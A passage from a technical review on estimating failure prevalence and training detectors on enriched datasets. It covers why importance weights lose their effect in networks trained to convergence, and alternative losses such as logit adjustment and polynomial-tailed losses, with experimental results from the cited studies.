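Under covariate shift, these methods can be wildly wrong. One example is the developer who sampled half of all long conversations and a twentieth of the short ones, and who uses length as the only feature. Long conversations make up 94% of the sampled failures, 71% of the sampled non-failures and 20% of deployment traffic. No mixture of 94% and 71% gives 20%, so adjusted count returns a prevalence of −230% and EM returns zero. Averaging the model's uncorrected probabilities gives the correct prevalence, 0.1%, because the risk at each length hasn't changed. In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, Moreo (2025) notes that such averages are accurate under covariate shift if the model is well calibrated, and that few studies have tested quantification under it.

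An impossible result like −230% is a warning, but a wrong assumption can also produce a plausible number. Garg and colleagues observe that several assumptions may fit the same unlabeled data but imply different corrections. The developer has to choose among them based on how the dataset was created.

If the dataset overrepresents some kinds of conversation within each class, researchers can reweight the detector's error rates to match deployment. Damke and Hüllermeier do this for social and shopping networks, where the labeled cases often come from one neighborhood. They weight each labeled case by how common similar cases are in the target data, and recalculate the confusion matrix with these weights. This method requires no new labels, but it assumes covariate shift and a good measure of similarity.

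Collected failures may also differ in kind from natural ones. In the earlier example, a detector caught 89.5% of hand-written failures but only 56.5% of natural failures in deployment, because more of the natural ones were subtle. With a false positive rate of 1%, adjusted count would give an estimate of 0.063% when the true failure rate is 0.1%. Differences among ordinary conversations can cause larger errors, because a rise of only 0.1 points in the false positive rate doubles the estimate, as it did for the judge.

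Igiraneza and colleagues need prior shift to hold only for the scores, which must have the same distribution within each class. Natural failures can therefore differ from collected ones in ways that don't affect the score. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* instead divides each class into subclasses and lets their shares change, so that blatant and subtle failures, for instance, would each have their own prevalence. Another relaxation, sparse joint shift, lets the label and a few features change together while the rest stays stable. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) describes it as closely related to label shift, and also mentions ExTRA, a method that allows label shift and covariate shift at once.

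The subclass approach requires examples of every subclass that occurs in deployment, and scores that differ between subclasses. If the developer has never collected examples of a certain kind of failure and the model scores it like an ordinary conversation, the developer can't detect it from the scores and can find it only by labeling a random sample of the traffic.

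## Why importance weights stop working in networks trained to convergence, from 2018

Weighting the loss by 1 for failures and 999 for ordinary conversations should make a model trained on the enriched dataset behave as if it had trained on deployment traffic, and for a small model it usually does. Suppose a small model can't distinguish 100 failures from 10 ordinary conversations, so it has to flag all 110 or none. Flagging them produces 10 errors and passing them produces 100, so without weights the model flags them. Weighting makes the 10 false alarms count as 9,990 errors, so the model passes them instead.

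*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve, where the line must miss somewhere. An overparameterized network can instead classify all 100 failures and all 10 ordinary conversations correctly, so a weight of 999 has no errors to multiply.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) compares logistic regression with a small neural network on two classes of points that form interlocking crescents. After 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), the logistic regression, which cannot separate the crescents, still favored the class with the larger weight. The neural network separated them perfectly at every weighting.

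In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022) trace statisticians' earlier warnings about this problem to Shimodaira's result that a correct model needs no weights, and to a 2014 paper by Wen, Yu and Greiner. Wen, Yu and Greiner showed that a model that brings a convex loss to zero also minimizes every reweighted version of that loss.

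### The maximum-margin limit

Cross-entropy, the usual negative-logarithm loss, never quite reaches zero. Once a linear classifier gets every training label right, doubling all its parameters doubles every log-odds and lowers the loss further, so no finite set of parameters is best. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018) that gradient descent then makes the parameters grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. Their direction, which alone determines the decision boundary, converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

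An example with log-odds m in favor of its correct label has a loss of about e^−m. If two examples have log-odds of 2 and 3, the first has about 2.7 times the loss of the second. When the parameters are ten times as large, the log-odds are 20 and 30 and the ratio is about 22,000. As the parameters grow, the examples nearest the boundary therefore supply almost all of the gradient.

Weights do not change which examples are nearest the boundary. As Wang, Chatterji and colleagues point out, giving an example a whole-number weight is the same as repeating it that many times, and the copies are all at the same point as the original. Suppose the model's only input is one number for each conversation, which is −2 or less for every ordinary conversation and 2 or more for every failure, with at least one conversation at each limit. The maximum-margin boundary is at 0. If the developer includes every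 ordinary conversation 999 times, the nearest one is still at −2, so the boundary stays at 0.

The effect of the weights fades gradually. Multiplying a loss of e^−m by 999 is the same as lowering m by ln 999 = 6.91, the familiar offset. In this example, the weights shift the intercept by half of that, 3.45, and the shift stays the same while the slope keeps growing. The boundary is at 3.45 divided by the slope:

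| Slope | Boundary with weights of 1 and 999 | Training steps, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | about 22,000 |
| 20 | 0.17 | about 10 trillion |

The last column follows from the logarithmic growth that Soudry and colleagues proved. The weights have no effect in the limit, but training may not reach it. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), Hill, LaBonte and colleagues retrained the last layer of two standard networks, the image classifier ResNet-50 and the language model BERT. After ten times the usual number of steps, the last layer had still not converged to the maximum-margin solution.

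Real networks may therefore stop responding to weights well before they reach that solution. A boundary at 0.35 instead of 0 changes few predictions if few new cases fall between the two. The theorem covers deep networks only in special cases, such as when training changes a single layer, so experiments were needed to test whether weights lose their effect in ordinary deep networks.

### Cats, dogs and paraphrases

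Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 small photographs of each from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They used 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favor of one class to 256:1 in favor of the other, and trained for 1,000 epochs with nine random seeds for each.

Early in training, the share of test images that the network classified as dogs followed the weights. By the end, there was no clear relationship. The same was true of images from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, which the network had never seen. Test accuracy was between 80% and 85% across the range of weights.

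The networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, while 78% of the nine seeds did so within a single weighting. Changing the weights seemed to matter no more than changing the random seed. The comparison slightly overstates the agreement between weightings, because Byrd and Lipton first took a majority vote over the nine seeds for each weighting, which removes some of the random variation.

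Weights arguably should not matter when each photograph shows either a cat or a dog, because the right answer is the same however common dogs are. To test a case where weights should matter, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. An image that clearly shows a dog then has odds of 19 to 1 of carrying the label "dog". With a weight of 256 on cats, the weighted odds are 19/256, or 0.07, so the best prediction for every image is "cat". The trained networks instead fitted the wrong labels along with the right ones, and the weights again made little difference.

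Byrd and Lipton found the same pattern in text when they fine-tuned BERT, or trained the already trained model further, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but with the more extreme weights, the share of pairs it called paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle. In the image experiments too, the differently weighted networks began to converge long after they had fitted every training label. This slow convergence may explain why weighting had seemed to work. Lipton and colleagues had trained their weighted networks on CIFAR-10 for only 10 epochs, while Byrd and Lipton found that test accuracy could take up to 200 epochs to settle.

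Some training choices preserved part of the effect:

| Addition to training | Effect of weights at the end |
|---|---|
| None | Almost none |
| Dropout, which switches off random units during training | Almost none |
| L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters | Partly restored |
| Batch normalization, which rescales values between layers | Partly restored |

The results for dropout and L2 regularization fit the theory, because only the L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing. But with L2 regularization, the effect of the weights depends on the size of the penalty, and Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose a penalty that gives the right weighting. They could not explain the result for batch normalization. The weights had an effect in a residual network with batch normalization and lost it when they removed the normalization, yet the normalized network still had large parameters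 in its last layer.

Vo repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale, with weights up to 128:1, 500 epochs and three seeds. By about epoch 230, the differently weighted networks had converged to classifying the same share of images as dogs. L2 regularization again restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout did not.

### What weights still change

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, supplied a proof for weighted training. They assume that every weight lies between 1/M and M for some fixed M. For a linear classifier on separable data, the distance between its direction after t steps and the maximum-margin direction is then at most a constant times

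[ln n + D(p*, w) + M] / (γ* × ln t)

where n is the number of examples and γ* the maximum margin. D(p*, w) measures how much the weights w differ from p*, the influence of each example on the maximum-margin boundary. As t grows, the bound goes to zero whatever the weights are. A larger M slows the guaranteed convergence, which agrees with Byrd and Lipton's finding that networks with extreme weights took longest to settle.

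The weights do affect how fast a network learns. It converges faster when the largest weights fall on the examples nearest the boundary, since D is then small. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) likewise find that weights help a network learn rare classes sooner but make no difference in the final phase. Xu and colleagues also derive a bound on the network's errors in the target population that depends on the margin reached so far. Good weights can therefore improve a network when training stops after a limited number of steps.

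Weights also keep their effect wherever the model cannot separate the data. Xu and colleagues split such a dataset into a part that a linear classifier can separate and a part it can't. The weights determine the final solution on the second part, as they do for the 110 conversations that a simple model can't tell apart.

For neural networks, they prove that as an added penalty on the parameters shrinks to zero, the margin approaches its maximum regardless of the importance weights. The proof requires that the network separates the data and that scaling its parameters scales its output in a regular way, which rules out the constant terms that most networks include. Their experiments used a network with only five hidden units, so Byrd and Lipton's evidence is still stronger for practical networks.

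### Weights that vary during training

Some methods adjust the weights as training proceeds. Group DRO, for example, keeps raising the weight of whichever group of examples has the highest loss. It might seem that a method which reacts to the model's weaknesses could avoid the problem, but Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that it often can't. (ERM, empirical risk minimization, is ordinary unweighted training.)

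The argument is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than examples and a squared-error loss. Every gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination of them fits all the labels. The importance weights affect the size of each addition, but a model that reaches zero training error must end at that combination.

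They checked this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Unweighted training, fixed weights and Group DRO all converged to the same parameters. Xu and colleagues had similarly found that when a second model learned the weights alongside the classifier, the weights drifted towards a constant.

Zhai and colleagues extend the squared-error result to very wide networks, where the difference between weighted and unweighted predictions shrinks to zero as the width grows. For the logistic loss, they prove that linear models converge to the maximum-margin classifier if the changing weights settle at positive values. They also show that a small L2 penalty is not enough, because a penalized network that still fits the training data almost perfectly makes predictions close to those of unweighted training. On the six digits, a penalty of 0.1 left the three methods in agreement, while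 a penalty of 10 separated them but kept the training loss above zero.

These proofs assume a linear or extremely wide network and no early stopping. Extremely wide networks behave almost like linear models during training, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to other networks. The proofs also depend on the loss. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues blame the exponential tail of cross-entropy for the weights' lack of effect, and show that a loss with a slower, polynomial tail lets the weights affect the final boundary.

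### Balanced training data and a skewed target

Much of the research on this problem starts with skewed training data and aims for good performance on balanced data. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues did this, as did Byrd and Lipton, who removed most of the cats or dogs from the training data and tried unsuccessfully to compensate with weights. A developer with an enriched dataset has the opposite problem, because the training data are balanced and the target data are skewed.

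Byrd and Lipton's main experiment is closer to the developer's situation because it combined balanced training data with weights that represented a skewed population. But they counted how many test images each network classified as dogs, and did not measure how well it would perform in that population. They came closer to measuring that in an experiment with all ten CIFAR-10 classes, where they applied the same weights to the training loss and to test accuracy. Weighting helped early in training, but the benefit faded as training continued.

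The maximum-margin argument applies to both skewed and enriched training data. A network that no longer responds to its importance weights tends to miss rare cases when trained on skewed data, but it raises too many false alarms when trained on enriched data, because its boundary suits a population in which half of all conversations are failures.

Long training also makes the predicted probabilities less reliable. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because it assigned higher probabilities to its remaining wrong answers. If the importance weights had no effect, the developer can still subtract the offset after training, but doing so when the weights worked would correct for the enrichment twice. Subtracting 6.91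 from log-odds of 30 also leaves a probability of almost exactly 1, so the developer needs to recalibrate such a network on held-out cases as well.

### Language models

Large language models first learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. If they go through that text only once, they don't interpolate it, so the main reason that importance weights lose their effect doesn't apply.

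Next-token prediction also differs from ordinary classification because the same context can have several correct continuations. If "yes" follows some context three times and "no" follows it once, no model can bring the loss to zero. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) proves that in linear models, under certain conditions, gradient descent makes the model's log-odds between such tokens match those in the data. The odds of "yes" would settle at 3 to 1, and a weight of 3 on the text with "no" should make them even.

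Fine-tuning a detector on 2,000 labeled conversations is closer to the cat and dog experiment. Each conversation is unique and has one label, so a large model may fit them all if training lasts long enough. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled as toxic or not, in which one class is 7.85 times as common as the other. They weighted the rare class up to match and trained until the loss was about 0.001. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of comments collapsed during training and ended no better than without weights.

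LaBonte and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted a small group of heavily weighted comments, which differs from the maximum-margin explanation. They also found that BERT never fitted all the labels in MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Whether fine-tuning fits every label therefore depends on the data as well as the model.

Developers often stop training long before convergence. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning a language model for three epochs, with each example weighted by quality and a mild penalty on large parameters. Weights can matter in runs that stop short of interpolation. *LaSeR* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion parameters to check its own answers, and weighting the two classes of answer reduced the model's bias towards the more common class. Neither project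 tested whether the weights would still have an effect after training to convergence.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Byrd and Lipton's experiment on a large generative language model, which would mean fine-tuning it with different class weights until it fits every label. The closest evidence comes from BERT, a much smaller model. A developer can run a simple version of the test by fine-tuning the detector twice, once with the weights of 1 and 999 and once without, and comparing the share of held-out ordinary conversations that each version flags. If the shares are nearly equal and well above zero, the weights have probably lost their effect.

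## Loss functions that restore the effect of weights, from 2019

Importance weights lose their effect because cross-entropy shrinks exponentially as a network becomes more confident, so from 2019 researchers tried changing the loss itself. Many of the new losses fit one formula, which Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* and called the vector-scaling loss. Let m be the log-odds that the network gives in favor of the correct label. Cross-entropy for two classes is ln(1 + e^−m), and the vector-scaling loss is

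ω × ln(1 + e^(ι − Δ × m))

Each class has its own importance weight ω, additive term ι and multiplier Δ. With ω = 1, ι = 0 and Δ = 1, the formula is ordinary cross-entropy.

Most experiments with these losses train on skewed data and measure balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in each class. The developer has the reverse problem, because the training data oversamples rare cases, so the corrections have to favor ordinary conversations instead of the rare class.

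### Wider margins for rare classes

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, started from a bound on a classifier's error in each class. The bound is roughly proportional to 1/(γ√n), where γ is the class's margin and n its number of training examples. Moving the boundary widens one class's margin and narrows the other's by the same amount. The sum of the two bounds is smallest when

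γ is proportional to 1/n^(1/4)

so a class with a sixteenth as many examples should have twice the margin. Their loss sets ι to C/n^(1/4), where C is a constant that the user tunes. An example with m = 3 and ι = 1 then has the loss that cross-entropy gives at m = 2, so training keeps pushing it away from the boundary for longer.

With 1,000 examples of each class, this rule gives both classes equal margins, so it corrects nothing. Cao and colleagues note that their technique also works for other known target proportions. If the developer multiplies each class's bound by that class's share of deployment traffic, the best margin for ordinary conversations is √999 (about 32) times as wide as the margin for failures.

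An additive margin matters only while the log-odds are similar to it in size. Cao and colleagues keep the log-odds from growing without limit by rescaling the last layer's inputs and parameters to a fixed length. They also use L2 regularization.

They also proposed delaying the importance weights until late in training, when the learning rate (the step size) falls. By that point, networks weighted from the start had learned worse features than unweighted ones. Kini and colleagues compiled results for a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 100 times as many images as the rarest. Balanced accuracy was 71.9% with cross-entropy, 73.4% with the new margins and 77.0% with delayed weights added, so the delayed weights contributed more. Zhao and Thrampoulidis mention earlier findings that weights can further improve modified losses.

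### Logit adjustment

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, chose the additive terms by Bayes' rule. Let f_y be the network's output for class y and π_y the share of that class in the training data. Their training loss is

−ln[e^(f_y + τ ln π_y) / Σ e^(f_j + τ ln π_j)]

where the sum runs over all classes j, and τ is normally 1. The alternative is to train with ordinary cross-entropy and then predict the class with the largest value of f_y − τ ln π_y. This second form is the familiar offset for finished models.

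Both forms aim at a balanced target. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) extends the method to any known target proportions. For two classes, *Learning Imbalanced Data with Vision Transformers* (2022) gives the constant as the log-odds of the class in training minus its log-odds in the target. For the developer, this is ln 1 − ln(1/999), or 6.91. The developer adds 6.91 to the network's log-odds of failure when calculating the loss and leaves it out in deployment. Training fits this sum to the enriched dataset, so the network's own output should fit deployment.

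In the vector-scaling formula, this means ι = 6.91 for ordinary conversations and −6.91 for failures. At the start of training, when all log-odds are near zero, the gradient from an ordinary conversation is 999 times as large as that from a failure. The additive terms therefore have the same effect at first as weights of 999 for ordinary conversations and 1 for failures.

The additive terms also lose their effect as m grows, as weights do, because ln(1 + e^(ι − m)) is then almost equal to e^ι × e^−m, in which e^ι is a constant weight. In the earlier example with one input, where ordinary conversations lie at −2 or below and failures at 2 or above, the additive terms put the boundary at 6.91 divided by the slope. This is 0.69 at a slope of 10 and 0.35 at a slope of 20, and it approaches zero as the slope grows. Kini and colleagues prove that, for linear classifiers on separable data, neither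 ω nor ι affects the final direction.

Mor and Carmon (2025) show in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* that the after-training form can still work. The developer chooses the offset after the slope has grown, so the offset can be as large as necessary. At a slope of 20, the standard offset moves the boundary by only 0.35, but tripling it (τ = 3) moves the boundary by about 1. Subtracting 3 × 6.91 produces the same decisions as dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 3 and then subtracting 6.91. Menon and colleagues recommend tuning τ because the probabilities from neural networks are often poorly calibrated.

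They compared the methods on four image collections with many rare classes. The table gives the balanced error, which is one minus balanced accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.2% | 61.6% | 53.1% | 38.7% |
| Margins of Cao and colleagues | 26.7% | 60.4% | 52.2% | 35.4% |
| Offset after training, τ = 1 | 22.6% | 58.2% | 49.7% | 34.0% |
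| Offset after training, best τ | 19.1% | 57.9% | 49.6% | 33.8% |
| Offset in the loss, τ = 1 | 22.3% | 56.1% | 48.9% | 33.6% |

The two forms are nearly equivalent at τ = 1. The theory behind this value assumes unlimited data. Tuning τ helped most on CIFAR-10. In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) tested other values of τ in the training loss on several long-tailed image collections and found that, on most of them, 1 was not the best value.

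The class counts may also be the wrong numbers to use. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) replaces them with the trained model's average predictions, much as Alexandari and colleagues advised for estimating prevalence. This raised accuracy in all 12 comparisons on ImageNet and iNaturalist, by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

Weights and additive terms can each make part of the correction. Weights of 1 and 31.6 combined with an offset of 3.45 would make the full correction, by an argument that Menon and colleagues give for the balanced case. Applying the full weights and the full offset together would divide the odds by 999 twice. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) tried a double correction of this kind on CIFAR-100. Accuracy was 45.8% with balanced sampling, 47.2% with logit adjustment and 45.0% with both. On the most common classes, it was over 62% with either method alone and 48.7% with both.

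### Multipliers and the vector-scaling loss

A multiplier keeps its effect because that effect grows with the log-odds. Late in training, the loss of an example is about e^(−Δ × m), so the examples nearest the boundary in each class have similar losses when Δ × m is similar for both. A class with a third of the other's multiplier therefore ends up with three times its margin. Kini and colleagues prove that a linear classifier on separable data converges to the boundary whose margins are exactly inversely proportional to the multipliers, whatever the values of ω and ι.

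Early in training, multipliers have the opposite effect. When the log-odds are near zero, the gradient from each example is proportional to its multiplier, so the class that should end up with the wider margin has less influence. Additive terms can counter this, which is why the vector-scaling loss includes both. In one of Kini and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10, the network had fitted about 93% of the training images after 200 epochs with multipliers alone, and about 97% with both multipliers and additive terms. After 300 epochs, the two versions had almost the same balanced accuracy.

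Their main experiments support the combination, but only weakly support the claim that multipliers matter most:

| Balanced accuracy | CIFAR-10, gradual imbalance | CIFAR-10, half the classes rare |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 71.9% | 62.7% |
| Weighted cross-entropy | 72.6% | 67.3% |
| Additive terms | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Multipliers | 79.6% | 73.3% |
| Both | 80.8% | 79.1% |

Kini and colleagues tuned the last three methods on the same balanced test set they used for the reported results, so these figures are somewhat optimistic. The vector-scaling loss also had an advantage because it includes the other two as special cases. Multipliers did better on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The terms in this experiment varied with both the bird and the background. After 300 epochs, accuracy on the worst group was 68.1% with cross-entropy,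 70.1% with additive terms, 75.4% with multipliers and 76.7% with both. Kini and colleagues did not tune the settings for this experiment.

A developer could easily implement multipliers in a way that has no effect. The formula above assumes that the network has one output, the log-odds of failure. Many networks have one output per class, and an earlier method called class-dependent temperature multiplies each output by its own constant. Mor and Carmon point out that with two classes, a linear model trained this way still converges to the maximum-margin boundary. The two outputs end up as positive and negative multiples of the same maximum-margin score, and rescaling them doesn't change which is larger. Multiplying the difference between the outputs by a constant that depends on the true class fixes this.

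With three or more classes, temperatures on separate outputs can affect the boundary. But Mor and Carmon prove that in some cases they leave the error on the worst class near 50%, where the corrected version would bring it close to zero. They also found no loss that was always best. In their model, a tuned offset after training did better when all classes were equally easy to recognize or the common ones were easier, while multipliers on the difference often did better when the rare classes were easier.

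### The polynomial-tailed loss

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues kept the importance weights and replaced the exponential tail of the loss. For log-odds m of at least β, their loss is

1 / (m − (β − 1))^α

and below β it can be any function that joins on smoothly and keeps the whole loss convex and decreasing, such as a rescaled logistic loss. In their experiments β is 1, so the tail is simply 1/m^α.

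Suppose two examples have log-odds of 2 and 3, and α is 1. Their losses are 1/2 and 1/3, a ratio of 1.5. If the parameters grow tenfold, the losses become 1/20 and 1/30, and the ratio is still 1.5. With cross-entropy, the ratio would rise from about 2.6 to 22,000. The examples nearest the boundary therefore never dominate the loss completely, and every example's weight continues to matter.

Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on separable data converges to the direction θ, of length 1, that classifies every example correctly and minimizes

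Σ w_i / (margin of example i)^α

where w_i is the importance weight. The limit does not depend on the starting point, on β or on the shape of the loss below β.

The next table compares the losses on the one-input example, assuming that all failures lie at 2, all ordinary conversations at −2, and the intercept can move freely. The middle column gives the first-step gradient from an ordinary conversation divided by the first-step gradient from a failure.

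| Loss | Gradient ratio at the start | Final boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, weights of 1 and 999 | 999 | 0 |
| Offset of 6.91 in the loss | 999 | 0 |
| Multipliers of 1 for failures and 1/3 for others | 1/3 | 1 |
| The same multipliers and the offset | 333 | 1 |
| Polynomial tail with α = 1, weights of 1 and 999 | 999 | 1.88 |

### Why the best weight can be the cube of the imbalance

A boundary that responds to the weights is useful only if the weights put it in the right place. Wang and colleagues studied this for training data in which one class is τ times as common as the other and test data in which the two are equally common. Each class forms a cluster of points, and the lines from the origin to the two cluster centers are perpendicular. The number of features d is much larger than the number of examples n. With α = 1 and a weight between τ³/2 and 2τ³ on the rare class, the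 test error is, with high probability, at most

exp(−c × n × ‖μ‖⁴ / (τ × d))

where ‖μ‖ is the distance of each center from the origin and c is a constant. At an imbalance of 10 to 1, the recommended weight is therefore about 1,000, while the ordinary importance weight is 10.

The cube comes from the way margins grow. In so many dimensions, the examples are nearly perpendicular, so a training step on one example mainly changes its own margin. An example with weight w and margin z has a gradient of w/z². Its margin is the sum of many such steps, which makes both z and the gradient proportional to the cube root of w. For the rare class to have the same total gradient as a class ten times its size, the cube root of w must be 10.

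In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier is wrong at least one time in eight if the imbalance is severe enough. Its errors fall on the rare class, and it misclassifies at least a quarter of that class. The threshold for severe imbalance is proportional to √n × ‖μ‖²/√d. In a simulation with 100 examples, a million features and an imbalance of about 10 to 1, cubing the weight made the error rates of the two classes almost equal.

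### Cats, dogs and hair color

Wang and colleagues then trained neural networks without regularization on two sets of images, until the networks fitted every training label. The first set, from CIFAR-10, had ten times as many cats as dogs, and its test set had 1,000 of each. The second was a 2% sample of CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and the task was to tell blond from dark hair. Its four combinations of hair color and sex had 1,446, 1,308, 468 and 33 training images, and the test set had 180 of each. The table gives the average test accuracy over ten random seeds with α = 1. The larger weights are the ordinary ones raised to the power 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2 for CelebA.

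| Images and weights | Cross-entropy | Polynomial tail |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 60.5% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 57.8% | 60.4% |
| CIFAR-10, larger | 57.4% | 63.0% |
| CelebA, none | 79.6% | 78.5% |
| CelebA, ordinary | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| CelebA, larger | 78.7% | 82.7% |

Weights helped only when the loss had a polynomial tail, and larger weights helped more. Without weights, this loss did worse than cross-entropy. After Wang and colleagues tuned α and the power of the weights, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 67.3%, more than 9 points above weighted cross-entropy and 7 points above unweighted cross-entropy. The best power was 3, the largest they tried.

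They tuned the competing losses on the same validation data:

| Loss on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | Standard error, points |
|---|---|---|
| Margins of Cao and colleagues | 58.7% | 1.6 |
| Multipliers | 60.2% | 1.6 |
| Additive terms | 66.9% | 2.1 |
| Polynomial tail | 67.3% | 0.8 |
| Vector scaling, published range of settings | 58.6% | 1.4 |
| Vector scaling, wider range | 69.3% | 0.9 |

The vector-scaling loss finished 2 points ahead of the polynomial tail, a gap that could be due to chance. Searching a wider range of settings had improved it by almost 11 points, so tuning mattered more than the choice among the best three losses. Additive terms alone beat multipliers alone, although in theory only multipliers affect the limit. The networks had fitted every training label, but they were probably still far from that limit.

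On CelebA, the tuned polynomial tail and vector scaling were nearly tied, at 82.4% and 82.6%. Their accuracy on the worst group was 53.3% and 51.3%, while training with ordinary cross-entropy on a subsample with groups of equal size reached 72.1%.

### Choosing weights and settings

The usual importance weight depends only on the two prevalences, but the best weight for these losses also depends on the model and the data. In the example with one input, the ratio of the margins is the square root of the ratio of the weights. In Wang and colleagues' high-dimensional setting, the margins vary with the cube root of the weights. Their theorem does not cover balanced training data with a skewed target. Cubing the developer's ratio of 999 would give a weight of about a billion, and there is no proof that this is a good choice.

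The ordinary weight can be wrong even when weights clearly work. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied retraining only the last layer of a network on data that it can't separate perfectly. Let R be the ratio of common to rare cases, p the share of rare cases, and δ the number of inputs to the layer divided by the number of examples. For a squared-error loss and bell-shaped clusters, the weight that equalizes the two classes' error rates is

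R + (R − 1) × δ / (2p − δ)

With p = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the weight that equalizes the error rates is 7, while the ratio of the classes is 4. If δ is 2p or more, no finite weight can equalize the error rates. *Importance Tempering* (2022) similarly reports that the best multiplier can differ from the importance weight and that users have to tune the multiplier by hand.

Tuning requires validation data that represent the target population, and a small set isn't enough to measure a low false positive rate. If the developer holds back 200 ordinary conversations, a single false alarm among them implies about 5,000 per million in deployment, five times the number of failures. The developer would need many more ordinary conversations for tuning than for training.

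### Accuracy without calibrated probabilities

Most of these experiments measure which class the network chooses, not whether its probabilities are correct. Logit adjustment at τ = 1 is designed to produce the correct probabilities in deployment, although an overconfident network will still get them wrong. The other losses generally aren't. Suppose that half of the conversations of some kind are failures in the enriched dataset. With multipliers of 1 for failures and 1/3 for ordinary conversations, and no additive terms, the loss is smallest when the network gives these conversations a failure probability of about 80%, even though the developer chose those multipliers to favor ordinary conversations. The correct probability in deployment is 0.1%.

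Platt scaling can correct such scores. But as with resampling, if a developer can move the threshold, a new loss helps only if it improves the ranking. Accuracy at a fixed threshold doesn't measure that. The fairest baseline is cross-entropy with an offset tuned after training. In Menon and colleagues' tests, this did about as well as the modified loss, and better on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues tested logit adjustment only as a training loss, so their results don't show whether the polynomial tail works better than a well-chosen threshold.

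### Tests on large pretrained models

Mor and Carmon fine-tuned CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned images, on skewed subsets of CIFAR-10. The results only partly supported their theory. Temperatures on separate outputs did about as well as multipliers on the difference but were more sensitive to tuning. The theory also recommends making the offset applied after training proportional to the number of examples in each class. With ten classes, this did slightly better than the usual logarithmic offset, but it did worse in the two tests with fewer classes and sharper imbalance.

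*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) used logit adjustment to fine-tune a large pretrained model. It warns that the method assumes prior shift, and that this assumption is hard to satisfy when a class has only a few training examples, because those examples may not represent the variety in the test data. Hand-written failures have the same problem, even if a developer has 1,000 of them.

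Research from 2025 and 2026 does not seem to include tests of the vector-scaling or polynomial-tailed loss on large generative language models. The evidence for both losses still comes mainly from image classifiers with balanced test sets and gives little indication of how many false alarms a language-model detector would raise at a prevalence of 0.1%.

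## Early stopping, regularization, subsampling and last-layer retraining, from 2019

Developers can also keep cross-entropy and change how long the network trains, how large its parameters can grow, which examples it trains on, or which layers they train. Importance weights gradually lose their effect because the parameters of a network that fits every label keep growing. L2 regularization and early stopping both limit that growth.

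### L2 regularization

L2 regularization adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. Once a network fits every label, each doubling of its parameter values lowers the cross-entropy by less than the last but quadruples the penalty, so the parameters stop growing at a finite size. The examples nearest the boundary then no longer supply the whole gradient, and the importance weights still affect the trained network. Byrd and Lipton explain their results this way.

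The size of the correction then depends on the penalty, a setting unrelated to prevalence, and the one-input example shows how strongly. Suppose all failures lie at 2 and all ordinary conversations at −2, in equal numbers. The developer uses weights of 0.002 and 1.998 and adds half the penalty coefficient times the squared slope to the average loss:

| Penalty coefficient | Final slope | Boundary |
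|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 5.1 | 0.68 |
| 0.00001 | 4.0 | 0.86 |
| 0.0001 | 3.0 | 1.16 |
| 0.001 | 1.9 | 1.96 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | 15 |

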